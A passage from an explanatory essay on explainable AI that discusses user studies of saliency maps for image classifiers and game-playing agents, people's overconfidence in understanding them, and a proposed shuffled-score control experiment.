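*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports the same difficulty with image classifiers. In the study, saliency maps helped people learn some of the features a network responds to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output for new images.

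Asking people how well they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them. In the study by Towers and colleagues, people were confident or very confident in 47% of their answers about SARFA maps, but only 24% of those answers were correct. Gyevnar and Towers therefore argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as ask whether they understood it.

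A map can also be convincing without being faithful to the network. The students who noticed the hint pixels were right, but they could not have known that from the map. The researchers knew because they had built the flaw into the agent. If a faulty method had highlighted the same pixels for the control agent, the students would probably have believed that too. A map that shaded whatever lay in the direction of the agent's next move would also help people predict that move, even if those objects had not affected the network's choice.

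Shuffled scores would therefore make a useful control. In a new version of the prediction task, all groups could see the same outlines of ghosts and pellets, shaded by object score for one group, by the fall in action margin for a second, by shuffled scores for a third, and not shaded for a fourth. If the group with shuffled scores did as well as the first two, the scores themselves would not be what helped. If it did worse than the group without shading, people would be trusting the shading even when it was wrong.
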